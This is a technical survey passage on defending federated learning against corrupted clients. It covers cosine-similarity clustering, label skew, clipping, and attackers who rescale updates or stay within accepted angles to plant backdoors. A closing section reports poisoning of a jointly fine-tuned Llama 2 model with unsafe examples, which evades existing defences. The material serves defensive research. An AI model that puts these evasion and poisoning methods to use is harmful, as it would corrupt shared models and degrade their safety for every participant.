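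Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, call this problem "Late-stage Failure" and argue that it defeats defences based on distance or angle in general. They reason that as the model converges, the length of every client's update tends to zero, and the benign updates then behave like random noise with a mean of zero. They conclude that a corrupted client that sends similar noise is indistinguishable from the rest, and that its similarity to the average update is negative about half the time, the same as for a benign client.

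The damage comes from the second step, where the true gradient vanishes and the error remains. Shrinking alone cannot cause it, because dividing every update by 1,000 leaves all the cosine similarities unchanged. The figure of one half is also wrong for the filter that Che and colleagues describe, which compares each update with an average that includes it. Ten independent noise vectors of equal length in many dimensions would each have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{10} = 0.32$ to their average. The filter rejects negative values, so it would accept nearly every client. The main conclusion still holds, since benign and corrupted clients would look the same.

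This is compatible with the theorem that the angles are most informative at a stationary point, because the two rest on different assumptions. The theorem requires each client's true gradient to be longer than its sampling error, whereas Che and colleagues assume that the true gradient vanishes. Gradients stay long when clients are incongruent, as in the theorem, because training on all of them keeps the model away from each client's own optimum. In Secure-CHG, the model has reached the optimum of every client, except for corrupted clients who only pretend that it has.

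Their main experiment fits the first description better. Two of ten clients relabelled dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, which conflicts with the labels of the other eight. Secure-CHG relies on this conflict, since it looks for clients whose loss remains high. Between rounds 21 and 50, the attack succeeded 47% of the time with plain averaging, 42% with Multi-Krum and 33% with a filter based on the angles of last-layer gradients. Those defences did badly, but the experiment doesn't show that the benign gradients had vanished, and it didn't test a two-way split by similarity. In the label-swapping test by Sattler and colleagues, also on CIFAR-10, the separation gap was still growing at round 50.

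*MUDGUARD* remarks that cosine similarity is unsuitable for converged models, but the remark rests on a case where the benign gradients probably vanished. The corrupted clients sent random noise, and the benign clients had label skew but agreed about the labels, so one model could suit them all. With plain cosine similarity, accuracy rose normally and then collapsed as the model approached convergence. When the server first subtracted the mean from each update, accuracy did not collapse, clustering improved during training, and the error rates fell almost to zero after convergence. Defences that use direction therefore do not always fail late in training.

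### Waiting or filtering every round

The best time in training to compare the angles depends on the kind of corruption. The following table applies when the benign clients are congruent with each other and the server uses plain averaging until it clusters the clients.

| Corruption | Early in training | Once training settles |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Resembles benign updates | Opposes benign updates |
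| Sign flipping by a minority | Opposes benign updates | Only noise on both sides |
| Independent random noise | Unlike the benign updates, which resemble each other | Benign updates may look just as random |
| Backdoor that causes no conflict | Mostly resembles benign updates | Gradients can vanish on both sides |

Waiting works best for label flippers, but their updates still enter the shared model in every round until the first split. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with permuted labels, this lasted for 50 rounds and held accuracy at about 20%. After the split, each group continues from a copy of the shared model, so the benign group inherits any backdoor the model has already learned, and further training on benign data may not remove it. Sattler and colleagues point out that the server can return to the shared model if a split makes performance worse, but this fallback is safe only when all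 the clients are benign.

A corrupted client can also postpone the split indefinitely. Suppose one of 20 equally weighted clients sends fresh random noise of length 10 in every round. The noise adds a component of length about 0.5 to the average update, which the other clients' updates don't cancel. With $\varepsilon_1 = 0.1$, the first test never passes and the server never clusters, although the length of its updates would make this client easy to recognise.

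Filtering in every round limits how long such a client can do damage, provided the filter detects it. But the filter then can't rely on the theorem's premise that the weighted gradients cancel. In the early rounds, label flippers do not yet stand out, so the filter may divide the clients by chance differences in their samples.

Later in training, successful filtering can cause the filter to fail. If it removes all the label flippers for long enough, the model approaches the benign clients' optimum and their gradients shrink until they are mostly noise. The model is still far from the flippers' optimum, so their gradients stay long and similar to each other. With a true gradient of length 1 and an error of 0.1, two flippers have a similarity of 0.99, while two benign clients have a similarity near 0. Because only the flippers now resemble each other, a two-way split may remove one benign client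 and keep the flippers in the larger group. Their updates would then push the model away from the benign optimum until the benign clients' gradients became similar again.

Secure-CHG combines the two approaches by filtering on angles early in training and relying on training loss later. It switches to loss when the loss improves by less than half its recent average improvement, and it switches back only if the loss rises sharply. Loss rarely falls smoothly, so one slow round can end the angle filtering while the angles are still informative.

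If a method clusters only once, a corrupted client can train honestly until the server has assigned it to a benign cluster, then attack in the next round. Che and colleagues include such dormant clients in their threat model. The original method could still separate a dormant client at a later split if the cluster settles again and the attack produces updates large enough to pass the second test.

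## Benign clients with different data

Choosing a good round to compare updates helps only if benign clients' updates in that round are more similar to each other than to corrupted clients' updates. Label skew can reverse this. Two benign clients with different classes may send updates that point in different directions, while a client with false labels may send one that closely matches a benign client's.

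### Similarity in the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the features that earlier layers extract from an image into one score per class. For an image with features $h$ and label $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this layer's weights is $(p - e_y)h^\top$. Here $p$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities, and $e_y$ is a vector of zeros with a 1 in position $y$.

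Suppose that a ten-class model still gives every class a probability of 0.1. If client $i$ holds only class $a$ and client $j$ holds only class $b$, the cosine similarity of their gradients is the product of a label part and a feature part:

$$\cos(G_i, G_j) = \cos(p - e_a,\; p - e_b)\cdot\cos(\bar h_a, \bar h_b)$$

The vector $p - e_a$ has $-0.9$ in position $a$ and 0.1 in the other nine positions. For two different classes, the inner product is $-0.09 - 0.09 + 8 \cdot 0.01 = -0.10$, and each vector has a squared length of 0.90. The label part of the cosine is therefore $-1/9$, the same as for the one-layer model in the FoolsGold demonstration, which used pixels instead of features.

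If the average features of the two classes have a similarity of 0.6, the updates of the two benign clients have a cosine similarity of $-0.07$. A corrupted client that labels images of class $a$ as $b$ shares its labels with the second benign client and its features with the first.

| | Benign, class a | Benign, class b | Corrupted, a labelled as b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, class a | 1 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
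| Benign, class b | −0.07 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Corrupted, a labelled as b | −0.11 | 0.60 | 1 |

Any of the usual linkages joins the corrupted client to the benign client with class $b$ and leaves the other benign client alone. With four clients holding class $a$, four holding class $b$ and two corrupted clients, the clients with class $a$ form a group of four and the rest form a group of six. A server that keeps the larger group discards every correctly labelled image of class $a$ and keeps the mislabelled ones. Under plain averaging, clients with correct labels for class $a$ would outnumber the corrupted ones two to one.

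Most clients hold several classes. The next table assumes that the average feature vectors of all classes have the same length, that any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and that there is no sampling error. The model again gives every class a probability of 0.1.

| Pair of clients | Similarity in the last layer |
|---|---|
| Both benign, all ten classes equally | 1 |
| Both benign, two classes each, one in common | 0.43 |
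| Both benign, two classes each, none in common | −0.14 |
| All ten classes, but one client swaps two of the labels | 0.78 |
| All ten classes, but one client flips every label (0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8 and so on) | −0.11 |

On balanced data, a client that flips every label is easy to detect, and a client that swaps one pair of labels is harder to detect. But the updates of two benign clients with no class in common are less similar than those of a balanced benign client and a client that flips every label. A fixed similarity threshold that accepts the benign pair would therefore also accept the label flipper.

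The two benign clients with classes $a$ and $b$ are nevertheless congruent, since a model that recognises both classes suits them both. Their updates conflict because the model can't yet distinguish the classes, so raising the score for $a$ on one client's images also raises it on the other's. The conflict should fade with training, as it did when Sattler and colleagues gave one client the digits 0 to 4 and another the digits 5 to 9, but a filter applied every round compares the updates before that happens.

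### Eight rules on skewed data

In their 2023 comparison, Li and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their main tests used both i.i.d. data and data split with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. As before, 5 of 20 clients were corrupted, and in federated averaging each client took 50 training steps per round.

They also tried to repair the clustering filter's blindness to length. Their version, ClippedClustering, records the lengths of all updates received so far and uses the median, $\tau$, as a cap:

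$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_k\|}\Big)$$

If $\tau$ is 2, an update of length 50 keeps its direction and shrinks to length 2. The server then clusters the clients and averages the larger group as before. Because most clients are benign, the corrupted ones cannot raise the median length above that of the longest benign update.

The results for federated averaging on CIFAR-10 were as follows. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and guessing gives 10.

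| Attack | Filter, i.i.d. | Clipped filter, i.i.d. | Plain averaging, skewed | Filter, skewed | Clipped filter, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 79.7 | 63.4 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| Inner product manipulation, ε = 0.5 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 56.9 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| Inner product manipulation, ε = 100 | 10.0 | 78.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 31.2 |
| Sign flipping | 10.0 | 78.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 24.3 |
| Label flipping | 75.6 | 63.1 | 51.6 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
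| A Little Is Enough | 78.1 | 77.7 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 56.5 |
| Random noise | 10.0 | 78.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 48.6 |

On skewed data, the unclipped filter gave almost no protection. It never beat plain averaging by more than half a point, and it did slightly worse than plain averaging against label flipping, where it had gained six points on i.i.d. data.

The clipped filter did very well on i.i.d. data, where sign flipping lowered its accuracy by less than 2 points. On skewed data, the same attack lowered its accuracy by 38 points, from 62.5% to 24.3%. The filter still beat plain averaging against the three attacks that had reduced plain averaging to guessing. Some of that advantage probably comes from the cap on update size and not from better detection. Clipping doesn't change the angles between updates, but it limits the harm a corrupted client does if it is placed in the larger group.

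Clipping also made some results worse. Against label flipping on i.i.d. data, it lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 63.1%, below the 69.5% of plain averaging. When clients sent single gradients instead of updates from 50 steps, the "A Little Is Enough" attack reduced accuracy on i.i.d. data to 10% with clipping, compared with 77% without it. Both filters would choose the same group from the same updates, so these differences must build up over many rounds as the two models become less alike.

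The other six rules did no better on skewed data. Two of them, Krum and trimmed mean, were described earlier. GeoMed takes the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, and AutoGM is a weighted version of GeoMed. Median takes the middle value of each parameter, and centred clipping limits how far each update can lie from the previous round's result.

| Rule | No attack, i.i.d. | No attack, skewed | Worst attack, i.i.d. | Worst attack, skewed |
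|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 72.0 | 27.1 | 54.5 | 10.0 |
| GeoMed | 72.9 | 28.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| AutoGM | 73.1 | 30.1 | 44.6 | 10.0 |
| Median | 80.7 | 57.6 | 65.0 | 17.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8 | 63.0 | 61.1 | 18.6 |
| Centred clipping | 80.0 | 63.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Clustering filter | 80.2 | 61.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Clipped filter | 79.7 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 24.3 |

On skewed data, each rule fell below 25% accuracy under at least one attack, and the clipped filter had the highest worst-case accuracy. Skew reduced the accuracy of Krum, GeoMed and AutoGM by more than half even without corrupted clients. These rules compute a single point close to the clients' updates, and no such point represents all clients when each holds different classes.

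Li and colleagues also plotted the cosine similarities between benign updates when there was no attack. With federated averaging, updates pointed in nearly the same direction on i.i.d. data, which explains why clustering worked there, but were less similar on skewed data. Single gradients varied widely on both kinds of data, and many pairs had negative similarities even on i.i.d. data. Each of these gradients came from only 64 images, so sampling error alone can make benign clients' gradients point in different directions.

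The damage depended heavily on the task. On MNIST, with the same Dirichlet parameter and attacks, the clipped filter reached 93.8% against sign flipping and never fell below 81%. MNIST digits vary little within a class and differ clearly between classes, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that results on them can overstate a method's performance on harder images. A defence that works on skewed MNIST data may therefore still fail on photographs.

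### Later tests

Some of the same researchers repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), with 60 clients, a different network for CIFAR-10 and up to 40% corrupted clients. With 20 local steps per round, the clipped filter again withstood most attacks with little loss of accuracy. They varied the label skew only for the "A Little Is Enough" attack, which became much more effective at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. Skew widens the spread of benign updates, and this attack keeps its updates within that spread.

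An independent test gave mixed results for clustering. Ranaweera, Ghari Neiat and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Federated Learning Through Secure Cluster-Weighted Client Aggregation*, compared their own method with several others, including one that groups updates before combining them. With 20% of clients corrupted and non-i.i.d. data, the accuracies after 100 rounds were:

| Data set | Label flipping, plain averaging | Label flipping, clustering | Gaussian noise, plain averaging | Gaussian noise, clustering |
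|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.5% | 83.4% | 69.1% | 81.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | 86.3% | 85.7% | 29.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.9% | 47.0% | 43.7% | 39.8% |

Clustering gained 11 points against label flipping on MNIST and lost 3 on CIFAR-10, so it was more useful on the easier images in this test too. Skew doesn't fully explain the loss on CIFAR-10, because clustering was also 2 points worse than plain averaging against label flipping when the CIFAR-10 data was i.i.d.

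*ProDiGy* (2025) tested other rules on CIFAR-10 with 3 of 10 clients corrupted. On i.i.d. data, three additions raised the worst-case accuracy of the median, trimmed mean, GeoMed and Krum to about 80%: clients took several local steps, clients smoothed their gradients over time, and the server averaged each update with its nearest neighbours. On non-i.i.d. data, neither the local steps nor the smoothing helped consistently. The contrast in the 2023 study therefore extends beyond its eight rules.

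The clearest recent evidence on wrongly rejected clients comes from *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), which tested FLAME, the defence that accepts one cluster with more than half of the clients. The experiments used four image data sets, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and 20 clients, four of which planted a backdoor. FLAME caught at least 99.8% of the corrupted clients, but it also rejected between 31.4% and 32.0% of the benign ones on every data set and under every attack.

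Such a constant figure suggests that it comes from FLAME's rule rather than the data. FLAME's minimum cluster size for 20 clients is 11. If it accepts exactly 11 clients, all benign, it rejects 5 of the 16 benign clients, or 31.25%. So FLAME seems to have kept the smallest cluster allowed, much as it did in the tests by Dou and colleagues.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on inputs without the trigger was 83.3% with FLAME and 90.1% with plain averaging. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 56.8% with FLAME and 69.8% with plain averaging. FLAME also adds noise to the model, which probably accounts for part of the loss. Abacha and colleagues tested a simplified version of Snowball, a defence that combines clustering with an anomaly detector. It was much stricter than FLAME, rejecting 14 of the 16 benign clients, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 54.9%.

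Abacha and colleagues' own defence did far better on the same data. It clusters clients by the cosine similarity of their updates in the layers where those updates differ most, then checks the rejected clients a second time. It caught at least 98.8% of the corrupted clients and rejected between 1.1% and 9.1% of the benign ones. This is good evidence that a method that starts with cosine similarity can still work under moderate label skew. The result depends on a threshold in the second check, which they chose using CIFAR-10. In that trial, the share of benign clients rejected ranged from 24.7% at the lowest threshold to 3.7% at the chosen one.

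Two other papers report positive results but provide less evidence about angles. *EBS-CFL* (2025) presents a robust clustered method that outperformed its competitors on non-i.i.d. CIFAR-100, but the method builds on IFCA, in which each client picks, from several models, the one with the lowest loss on its own data. *GShield* (2025) does cluster by cosine similarity, and claims reliable detection on non-i.i.d. data without assumptions about how the data are distributed. But it presumes that the dominant dense cluster is benign, which is itself an assumption about the data. In the example with classes $a$ and $b$, the largest cluster contains both corrupted clients.

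### A corrupted client among varied benign ones

Accuracy shows only the outcome of a defence. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined the updates themselves. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 and selected 10 at random in each round. One of the 100 clients planted a backdoor triggered by a small pattern of pixels.

This client's data set was within the typical range for size and label skew, whereas some benign clients had data sets that were both very large and very skewed. Its updates were on average slightly shorter than most benign ones. Li, Gu and colleagues also projected the last-layer weights onto the two directions in which they varied most, and the corrupted models lay in the middle of the benign ones in both direction and distance.

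Detection most often misjudged benign clients with long and variable updates. A filter that looks for outliers can therefore both accept the corrupted client and reject benign clients with a lot of unusual data. These measurements used update length and principal components instead of pairwise cosine similarities, and they cover one corrupted client in one setting. They weaken the premise that corrupted clients are outliers, but they don't show how a particular clustering rule would have divided the clients.

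When benign clients' data vary more, it also takes fewer corrupted clients to affect the model. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, measured the angles between benign clients' updates on handwriting data. The angles were wider at lower values of the Dirichlet parameter, where clients' data differ more, and stayed fairly constant throughout training. At wider angles, the benign updates cancel more in the average, so a smaller number of coordinated corrupted clients can outweigh them.

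A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. If many benign updates have length 1 and an average pairwise similarity of $c$, their mean has length about $\sqrt c$. Corrupted updates of length 1 that all agree lose nothing to cancellation. A corrupted share $p$ then contributes as much to the average as the benign clients do when $p = (1-p)\sqrt c$, so that

$$p = \frac{\sqrt c}{1 + \sqrt c}.$$

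This is 41% for $c = 0.5$ and 12% for $c = 0.02$. In the second case, corrupted clients could steer the model of a server that relies on an honest majority, even when that assumption holds by a wide margin.

Lai and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind, in which the required number of corrupted clients falls as the mean and variance of the angles rise. Their formula appears to replace the cosine of an angle $\beta$ with $1 - \beta^2/2$. This approximation is accurate for small angles but becomes negative beyond 81°, so the formula is least reliable when the data vary most.

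The effect was smaller in their experiments than the theory suggests. With 1% of clients corrupted and no defence, the backdoor succeeded 83.3% of the time at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01 and 79.9% at 100. For one personalised training method, the success rate rose slightly as the data became more alike. The success rates of two older attacks also changed little with the degree of skew.

In their measurements, corrupted clients formed a tight cluster only if they coordinated. Those that trained separately on their own poisoned data scattered as widely as benign clients, because their data were just as varied. Label skew can therefore hide independent corrupted clients from both the majority rule and FoolsGold, which looks for suspiciously similar updates.

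### Rare data and corruption look the same

The ten digit-labelling clients illustrated an ambiguity that better measurements cannot remove. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes the same ambiguity for a single client with a very unusual update. The server should ignore the update if the client is corrupted, but the update is especially valuable if the client holds specialised data that no other client has.

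Suppose 20 clients train one parameter $x$, and all their losses have curvature 1. The loss is lowest at $x = 0$ for 16 clients and at $x = 1$ for the other four. If the four are benign clients with rare data, the best shared model is $x = 0.2$, which minimizes the average loss. If they are corrupted, the best shared model is $x = 0$. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any algorithm ends at least 0.1 from the best model in one of them.

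More rounds or more data per client won't help, because there is no sampling error to reduce. A record of past updates doesn't help either, because rare data push a client's updates in an unusual direction every round, just as a persistent attack does. The defence by Abacha and colleagues accumulates scores over rounds to separate persistent attackers from benign clients that look odd for a single round. This can correct chance errors in the clustering, but it doesn't help a benign client that looks odd every round.

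Karimireddy and colleagues turn the argument into a general lower bound. Let $\delta$ be the share of corrupted clients, and let $\zeta^2$ bound the average squared distance between a benign client's gradient and the mean benign gradient. For any algorithm, there are losses for which the true gradient at the final model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f\|^2 \;\ge\; \Omega(\delta \zeta^2),$$

where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. The gradient would be zero at the best model. In the example with 20 clients, $\delta$ is 0.2, $\zeta^2$ is 0.16 if the four are benign, and the unavoidable squared error is 0.01.

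The bound on the length of the error grows as the benign clients' data become more varied. Doubling the differences between their gradients, measured by $\zeta$, doubles the bound, while halving the share of corrupted clients reduces it only by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. With i.i.d. data, both $\zeta$ and the bound are zero.

A large enough model offers a partial way out. Karimireddy and colleagues replace the fixed limit on the differences by one that shrinks during training:

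$$\mathbb{E}_j\,\|\nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f(x)\|^2 \le B^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

At the best shared model the right-hand side is zero, so every benign client's gradient must be zero. The benign clients are therefore congruent, as clients with label skew can be when the network is large. As training goes on, the benign clients' gradients grow closer, and a corrupted client that keeps pushing the model elsewhere becomes easier to detect. Under this condition, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the true optimum despite the corrupted clients.

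Both sides of the condition shrink as the gradients shrink, so it limits angles as well as distances. A smaller $B$ requires the benign gradients to agree more closely in direction, even when they are short.

The proof also requires that $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant measuring the quality of the rule for combining updates. If $c$ is 1 and 20% of clients are corrupted, $B^2$ must be below 0.083, so benign gradients of equal length must have an average pairwise similarity above 0.92 throughout training. With 1% corrupted, the similarity must still exceed 0.37. When benign updates are almost at right angles, as Charles and colleagues found on realistic data, $B^2$ can be close to 50. The factor of 60 is probably larger than necessary, but the theorem as stated covers only mild differences between clients, not the strong label skew in the tests with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1.

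### The cost to benign minorities

A filter that rejects unusual clients can keep the model from learning parts of the task. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this without any corrupted clients. They trained on MNIST with 20 clients and made each digit class smaller than the one before. In the non-i.i.d. version, the clients held different classes.

| Rule | i.i.d. | Non-i.i.d. | Non-i.i.d. with bucketing |
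|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, a seemingly tolerable accuracy of 80% or 90% means the model has learned only the two or three largest classes. If each of the ten digit classes were half the size of the previous one, the largest two would make up 75% of the examples and the largest three 88%, so a model could reach 88% accuracy while ignoring the other seven digits.

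Average accuracy understates the harm to people whose clients are excluded. If a class makes up 1% of the test data, getting every example of it wrong lowers average accuracy by at most one percentage point. Lai and colleagues raise the same problem with tests of attacks, where a good average can hide very poor results for some clients, and they recommend reporting results for each client.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups of size $s$, and passes the averages to a rule such as Krum. Each average mixes the data of several clients, so a rare class is less likely to be left out every time. With $s = 2$, the median recovered 15 points in their test.

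For benign updates of equal length with an average similarity of 0.1, averaging them in pairs raises the similarity between buckets to about 0.18. But one corrupted member corrupts the whole bucket, so if 20% of clients are corrupted and each lands in a different pair, 40% of the buckets are corrupted. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing reduces the differences only on average over the random shuffles. In some rounds it may not reduce them at all, and those rounds give an attacker the best opportunity. *Blades* reports that bucketing performed worse than the other defences in its tests. Bucketing also makes it harder to identify the corrupted clients, because the server compares averages instead of individual updates.

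Wrongful rejection does more harm when it keeps hitting the same clients. If FLAME rejected 5 of 16 benign clients at random in each round, the chance that a given client missed ten rounds in a row would be about 1 in 110,000, so every client's data would still reach the model regularly. If FLAME rejected the same five each time because of their data, the model would never learn from them. The false-positive rate, which most studies report, is the same in both cases.

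The original clustered method harms a benign minority less, because the clients it splits off keep their own model. But congruent clients that the server separates by mistake lose the benefit of the other clients' data. A group that holds only class $a$ would keep training a model that can reach zero loss by predicting $a$ for every input.

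## Corrupted clients that rescale, imitate or regroup

Most of the corrupted clients described so far don't adapt to how the server handles their updates. An attacker who knows that the server compares angles can change the length of a client's update, which cosine similarity ignores. The attacker can also keep the update's direction just inside the range the server accepts, or influence how the server groups the other clients. A client that trains on harmful text may not need these tactics, because its update can look ordinary without them.

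### Updates that are too long

An update that is too long can ruin the model even if it points in the right direction. Suppose that 20 clients train a single parameter $w$, and that every client's loss is lowest at $w = 0$. In each round, 19 benign clients send $-0.5w$, which would take the model halfway to the minimum, and one corrupted client sends $-50w$. The average update is

$$-\frac{19 \cdot 0.5 + 50}{20}\,w = -2.975\,w,$$

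so the parameter moves from $w$ to $-1.975w$. A model that starts at $w = 1$ is about 900 away from the minimum after ten rounds. Any two updates in the same round have a similarity of exactly 1, so no clustering by angle can identify the corrupted client.

In Li and colleagues' tests on i.i.d. CIFAR-10 data, one corrupted client among 20 was enough to make the unclipped filter vulnerable to random noise, sign flipping and strong inner product manipulation. These attacks change an update's direction as well as its length, but clipping largely stopped them on i.i.d. data, so much of the damage must have come from the change in length.

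In the one-parameter example, capping update lengths at the median shortens the corrupted update to $-0.5w$, and the model moves halfway to the minimum as intended. The cap limits each client to roughly its fair share of influence.

The cap in ClippedClustering is looser than this, because it is the median of all lengths since training began, and updates usually get shorter as a model settles. If the lengths fall steadily from 10 to 1, the median at the end is about 5.5. Five corrupted clients could then each send an update 5.5 times as long as a benign one and together outweigh the other 15 by 27.5 to 15. A median over the current round alone would avoid this lag.

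### Updates inside the accepted angle

Clipping doesn't limit direction. Suppose that 15 benign clients all send the same update of length 1, and that 5 corrupted clients send another update of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ to it. If the server accepts all of them, the average turns away from the benign direction by an angle $\varphi$, where

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{5\sin\theta}{15 + 5\cos\theta}.$$

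At $\theta = 30°$ the average turns by about 7°, and at $\theta = 90°$ by about 18°. It turns the most, by 19.5°, when the corrupted updates are at about 109° to the benign ones.

A turn of 7° barely slows training, since the average still moves 97% as far in the benign direction as it would without corrupted clients. The sideways movement is a bigger concern. It is 0.125 per round, which adds up to 12.5 over 100 rounds if the corrupted clients keep pushing the same way and no benign client's data counteract it. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor gradually at this angle, but would need a wider one to ruin the model.

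The server has to allow such an angle because benign clients have different data. If the 15 benign updates have length 1 and an average pairwise similarity of $c$, their mean has length $m = \sqrt{(1 + 14c)/15}$, and a typical benign update is at an angle of $\arccos m$ to that mean. The next table shows what happens if five corrupted clients all send updates in one direction, at the same angle to the benign mean.

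| Average similarity of benign updates | Typical angle to the benign mean | Turn caused by five corrupted clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18° | 5° |
| 0.5 | 43° | 13° |
| 0.25 | 57° | 21° |
| 0.1 | 66° | 30° |

In every row, the corrupted clients are at no larger an angle from the benign mean than a typical benign client, so a limit on that angle cannot exclude them without also excluding many benign ones. They might still be detectable by being too similar to each other, which is what FoolsGold tests for.

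#### A test against an attacker who knows the rule

Li and colleagues tested ClippedClustering against an attacker that knows the clustering rule and sees every benign update. All the attacker's clients send the same update, scaled to the maximum length the cap allows. They point it as far from the benign average as they can while staying in the larger cluster.

How far a corrupted update can point away from the larger group's centre depends on the benign clients. Under the test, the server accepts an update only if its similarity to that centre is at least the average similarity between the two groups that the benign updates would form on their own. A threshold of 0.8 allows an angle of up to 37°, and a threshold of 0.1 allows up to 84°. The larger group's centre also differs from the benign average, which lets the attacker deviate further from that average.

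| | One gradient per round | 50 local steps per round |
|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. data | Little harm up to 15% corrupted; unstable or rising loss above 25% | More tolerant; the MNIST model converged at every share tested |
| Skewed data | Diverged at 15% | Did not converge above 15% |

The defence failed on skewed data even though only three of the 20 clients (15%) were corrupted. The difference between the rows is consistent with the geometry, since skew widens the accepted angle.

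Accuracy can stay high despite this kind of damage. In one run on skewed MNIST data with 15% of clients corrupted, the loss passed 100,000 after 4,000 rounds, but accuracy stayed at 92%. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, and the attack usually left that class unchanged while badly distorting the probabilities. A server that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem, and the model would have been useless for any purpose that relies on its confidence.

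### Changing how the server groups benign clients

Training a separate model for each cluster relies on the clusters reflecting the benign clients' data. Corrupted clients can do harm by distorting the clusters, even if their own updates have little weight in any average.

Suppose that two equally large benign groups have losses $w^2/2$ and $(w-1)^2/2$. With separate models, both groups reach a loss of zero. If corrupted clients cause the server to merge the groups, the shared model settles at 0.5 and each group has a loss of 0.125. Removing the corrupted clients from the average afterwards doesn't help, because the server is still averaging two benign groups whose optimal models differ.

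Vo and colleagues attack the grouping directly. Their corrupted clients first cause the server to put benign clients with different data distributions in the same cluster. They then increase the difference between each client's best model and its cluster's shared average. The attack requires no knowledge of the benign clients or the server's defence.

The attack was tested on two clustered schemes: FL+HC, which groups clients by hierarchical clustering of their updates, and PACFL, which compares compact summaries of the clients' data. It harmed up to 54% of clients, with accuracy losses of up to 48%. With only 0.1% of clients corrupted, it still harmed about 4% of clients, or roughly 40 for each corrupted one.

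Existing defences gave limited protection. Under FL+HC, the attack still harmed up to 38% of clients when the server used FLAME or FLTrust, which compares updates with one the server computes on trusted data. The harmed clients' accuracy fell by 18% to 38%. One likely reason is that both defences set the weight of each update but don't correct a cluster that contains the wrong benign clients.

Less sophisticated interference does less damage. In *Federated Learning Clients Clustering with Adaptation to Data Drifts* (2024), the server groups clients by the proportion of each class they report holding. Some clients misreported these proportions by shuffling them when they registered. Whatever share of clients did this, the clustered models were still more accurate than a single shared model. But these clients shuffled at random and did not coordinate, and outperforming a single shared model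 is the least to expect of a method designed to do so.

### Language models and unsafe text

Several recent studies examine clients that jointly fine-tune a language model. The clients usually train with LoRA, which keeps the original model fixed and learns small additional matrices, so an update contains only the changes to those matrices. A corrupted client can follow the protocol while training on examples in which the model answers harmful requests.

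*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the similarity of updates reveals corrupted clients. Six benign clients held ordinary instructions and conversations from three data sets, and four corrupted clients held unsafe examples from two other data sets. After 100 rounds, the cosine similarities between their updates showed no clusters. Krum gave no weight to two of the benign clients.

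Ye and colleagues explain this by the similarity of the two tasks. Both kinds of client train the model to answer requests directly and in detail, and they differ mainly in which requests they include. Under the separation theorem, the clients may be congruent, because one model can both help with ordinary requests and comply with harmful ones. Their updates would conflict if benign clients held many examples of refusing harmful requests, but ordinary conversations alone don't train the model to refuse them.

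This is fairly weak evidence about clustering in general. It comes from one round at the end of training, when the updates of congruent clients may be mostly noise, and from looking at a chart rather than running a clustering algorithm.

The main experiments tested the safety of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned by ten clients, three of them corrupted. With one pair of data sets, an automated judge rated 66% of the model's answers to harmful requests as safe when no client was corrupted, and 26% after the attack. With six defences, including Krum, trimmed mean and FoolsGold, the rate was still between 24% and 28%. The abstract understates the largest gain from any existing defence, giving it as 4 percentage points. With other data, one defence gained 15 points on a simpler test that searches answers for certain phrases, though this was less than a third of the drop caused by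 the attack.

The set-up was hard for any defence that compares clients, because the server selected only three of the ten in each round. The chance that at least two of the three were corrupted is

$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}\binom{7}{1} + \binom{3}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{22}{120} \approx 18\%,$$

so the corrupted clients had a majority in almost one round in five. Small numbers are probably not the whole explanation, since Krum also helped little with 50 or 100 clients.

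Repairing the model after training worked much better. The server fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of ordinary help and safe refusals, which raised the share of safe answers from 26% to 84% when another language model wrote the examples. This avoids having to identify corrupted clients, but the server has to know what kind of harm to repair.

#### Direction contains more than pairwise similarity shows

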